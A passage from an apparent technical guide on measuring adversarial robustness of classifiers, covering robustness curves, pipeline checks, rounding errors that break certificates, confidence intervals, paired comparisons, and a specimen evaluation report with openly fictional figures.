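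They recommend minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision and so give the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. To summarize a curve, they divide the area under it by the area for a hypothetical network that matches the most robust network in the group on each image. In one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, the first scored higher at the standard ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (70.3 versus 58.9 percent), but the second scored slightly higher over the whole curve (60.4 versus 59.5 percent). Rankings also depend on the norm, and the network that ranked first of 20 under ℓ∞ ranked 16th under ℓ2.

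The area under a robustness curve includes accuracy at every ε, even where the classifier is already useless. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) counts only the part of the curve where accuracy stays above a minimum useful level. With a minimum of 70 percent, a network trained against ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained against larger perturbations, which had gained robustness mainly where their accuracy was already below 70 percent. For a fraud detector, a minimum on the robust true positive rate would make more sense than one on accuracy.

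Scionis and colleagues choose a set of minimum-norm attacks for a fixed number of queries (forward and backward passes through the network). On one ImageNet network, the 12,000-query set cut robust accuracy to 15.5 percent at an ℓ2 radius of 3, versus 20.3 percent under AutoAttack. But at the standard ℓ∞ radii, AutoAttack was stronger on eight of the 13 networks not used to choose the attacks. An evaluator who has the compute to run both should pool their results.

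More queries can only lower a measured curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new network early if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established network's curve after 12,000. This shows that the new network ranks lower under these attacks, but the true ranking could differ because a stronger attack could still lower the established network's curve.

### Checking the result through the whole pipeline

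An attack can succeed in the evaluator's software but fail in the real system. Before sensor data reaches the CERN network, the system rescales each stretch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds zeros to reach a fixed length. An attack on the network's input can change the added zeros or shift the mean, which no real signal could do.

Fink and colleagues report two figures. The first is the share of examples that survived according to the attack software. For the second, they ran each attacked signal through the real system and counted the attack as a success only if the perturbation was allowed and the prediction still changed.

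| What the attack took into account | Library | Survived, according to the tool | Survived, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All processing and the full noise model | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Same | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Same, but with mean and standard deviation frozen | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Same, but with changes to the added zeros allowed | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| All processing, but a simpler noise limit | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
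| No processing and the simpler limit | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

In the last row, the tool made the network look almost defenceless, but most of the successful attacks it found were impossible in practice. In the third and fourth rows, the check leaves too few failures because the attack used up its search on changes that the real system would undo or never allow. As with fraud records, the attack has to apply the rules during the search.

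A pipeline check has to test every rule that defines the perturbation set, and it is unclear from the fifth row whether this one did. The full noise model allows mostly noise that affects both sensors together, while the simpler limit lets each sensor vary freely. If the check passed only allowed perturbations, the simpler attack found valid failures that the main one missed, and the true figure is at most 66.9 percent. But Fink and colleagues describe the check as covering the added zeros and each sensor's own limit, so it may have accepted noise that the full model forbids.

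### Rounding errors, hardware and batch size

Certificates rely on exact arithmetic, so floating-point rounding can make them wrong. For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, and rounding can make the computed distance slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited this error. They moved an input straight towards the boundary by the full certified radius, then tried many neighbouring floating-point values until the decision changed. When they measured the perturbation's length in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, they broke more than 50 percent of certificates for random linear classifiers and up to 15 percent for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They broke fewer, but still some, when the true length also had to be within the radius.

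Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is unreliable because rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower bound that is rounded down and an upper bound that is rounded up. The lower end of the final interval is a safe radius. Evaluators who report a certificate should say whether their software uses interval arithmetic. For randomized smoothing, they should also report the noise σ, the number of samples and the error probability α, which together cap the radius.

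Rounding also makes scores depend on the hardware and on how many examples the computer processes at once (the batch size), because both can change the order in which it adds numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. The differences in a network's score are usually tiny, so they change a decision only if the score is very close to τ. They can matter more during an attack, because they can flip the sign of a gradient coordinate near zero and send projected gradient descent along another path.

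Leaving a network in training mode has a much larger effect. In that mode, many networks rescale each example by the average of its batch, so its score depends on the other examples in the batch.

Scionis and colleagues publish the seeds, the graphics processor and the batch size for each network. An evaluator can also save the attacked inputs and classify them again one at a time on the operator's hardware. Counting the decisions that change shows whether rounding matters.

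### Sampling error and paired comparisons

If 60 percent of 1,000 independent test examples are counted as robust, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.55 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from 57 to 63 percent. This interval accounts only for the random choice of examples, not for failures the attack missed. If the attack missed half of the failures, only 20 percent of the examples are robust.

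Small samples can even reverse the expected effect of a stronger attack. In the RobustBench documentation on the Ecosyste.ms page, an example network has a robust accuracy of 52 percent on 50 CIFAR-10 images under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its official figure, with all four attacks, is 59.53 percent. Extra attacks cannot raise robust accuracy on the same images, so the gap must come mainly from the choice of images. With 50 images, the margin of error is 14 points.

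For rare classes, the number of positives in the test set matters more than its total size. One of the four datasets in FraudBench has 284,807 card payments, of which only 0.17 percent are fraudulent. Zeng and colleagues used a tenth of the data and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set. The area under the precision–recall curve on clean data averaged 0.683 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.189. If six out of ten frauds are still detected under attack, the exact 95 percent interval for the robust true positive rate is 26 to 88 percent.

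The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. The data for the CERN network consist of 1,689 labelled stretches from hundreds of scans, so many stretches share a scan and may fail together. Resampling whole scans would give a more reliable interval than resampling single stretches.

When comparing two classifiers, evaluators should attack both on the same examples and count those on which only one is robust. Suppose classifier A is robust on 600 of 1,000 examples and B on 620. On 45 examples only B is robust, and on 25 only A is. The difference is (45 − 25)/1,000, or 2 points, and its standard error is

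√(45 + 25 − (45 − 25)²/1,000) / 1,000 = 0.83 points.

The 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points in favour of B. Treating the two results as separate samples would give an interval from −2.3 to 6.3 points, which includes zero and so would not show which classifier is better. Pairing narrows the interval because most examples are either easy for both classifiers or hard for both. If 220 examples favoured B and 200 favoured A, the difference would still be 2 points, but the paired interval would run from −2 to 6.

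### A specimen report

The filter in this example is fictional, and so are all the figures. It flags forged identity cards in uploaded photographs.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | CardCheck 2.1 (fictional); positive means "forged" |
| Test data | 1,000 forged and 1,000 genuine cards, none used in training; misclassified cards included; list published |
| Threshold | τ = 0.80, set for a 1% false positive rate on 20,000 other genuine cards; frozen before the attack |
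| Output | Log-odds divided by 1.6, logistic function, clipping to [0.001, 0.999]; positive if s ≥ τ |
| Perturbation set | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, before any other scaling; values stay between 0 and 1 |
| Attack | Projected gradient descent on unclipped log-odds: 200 steps, step sizes ε/4 and ε/10, five restarts each, seeds 1–5; then Square Attack with 5,000 queries, seed 1; both classes attacked |
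| Result kept | Worst score per card over all steps and attacks, after rounding to 8-bit pixels and rerunning the whole system |
| Clean rates | True positive rate 91.0%, true negative rate 98.8% |
| Robust true positive rate | At most 62.0% (95% interval for sampling error: 59.0–65.0%) |
| Robust true negative rate | At most 93.0% (95% interval for sampling error: 91.2–94.4%) |
| Certified rates | At least 35.0% for forged cards and 71.0% for genuine ones in this test set; bound propagation with interval arithmetic |
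| Robust true positive rate by radius | 91% at 0, 85% at 1/255, 77% at 2/255, 62% at 4/255, 31% at 8/255 |
| Attack checks | No zero gradients at the first step; going from 100 to 200 steps lowered the robust true positive rate by 0.4 points; no card survived at ε = 1 |
| Comparison with version 2.0 | Same forged cards and same false positive rate; only 2.1 robust on 70, only 2.0 robust on 40; difference 3.0 points (95% interval 1.0–5.0) |
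| Computing | 32-bit arithmetic, batch size 100; processor and library versions published; rerunning the saved images one at a time changed 2 of 2,000 decisions |
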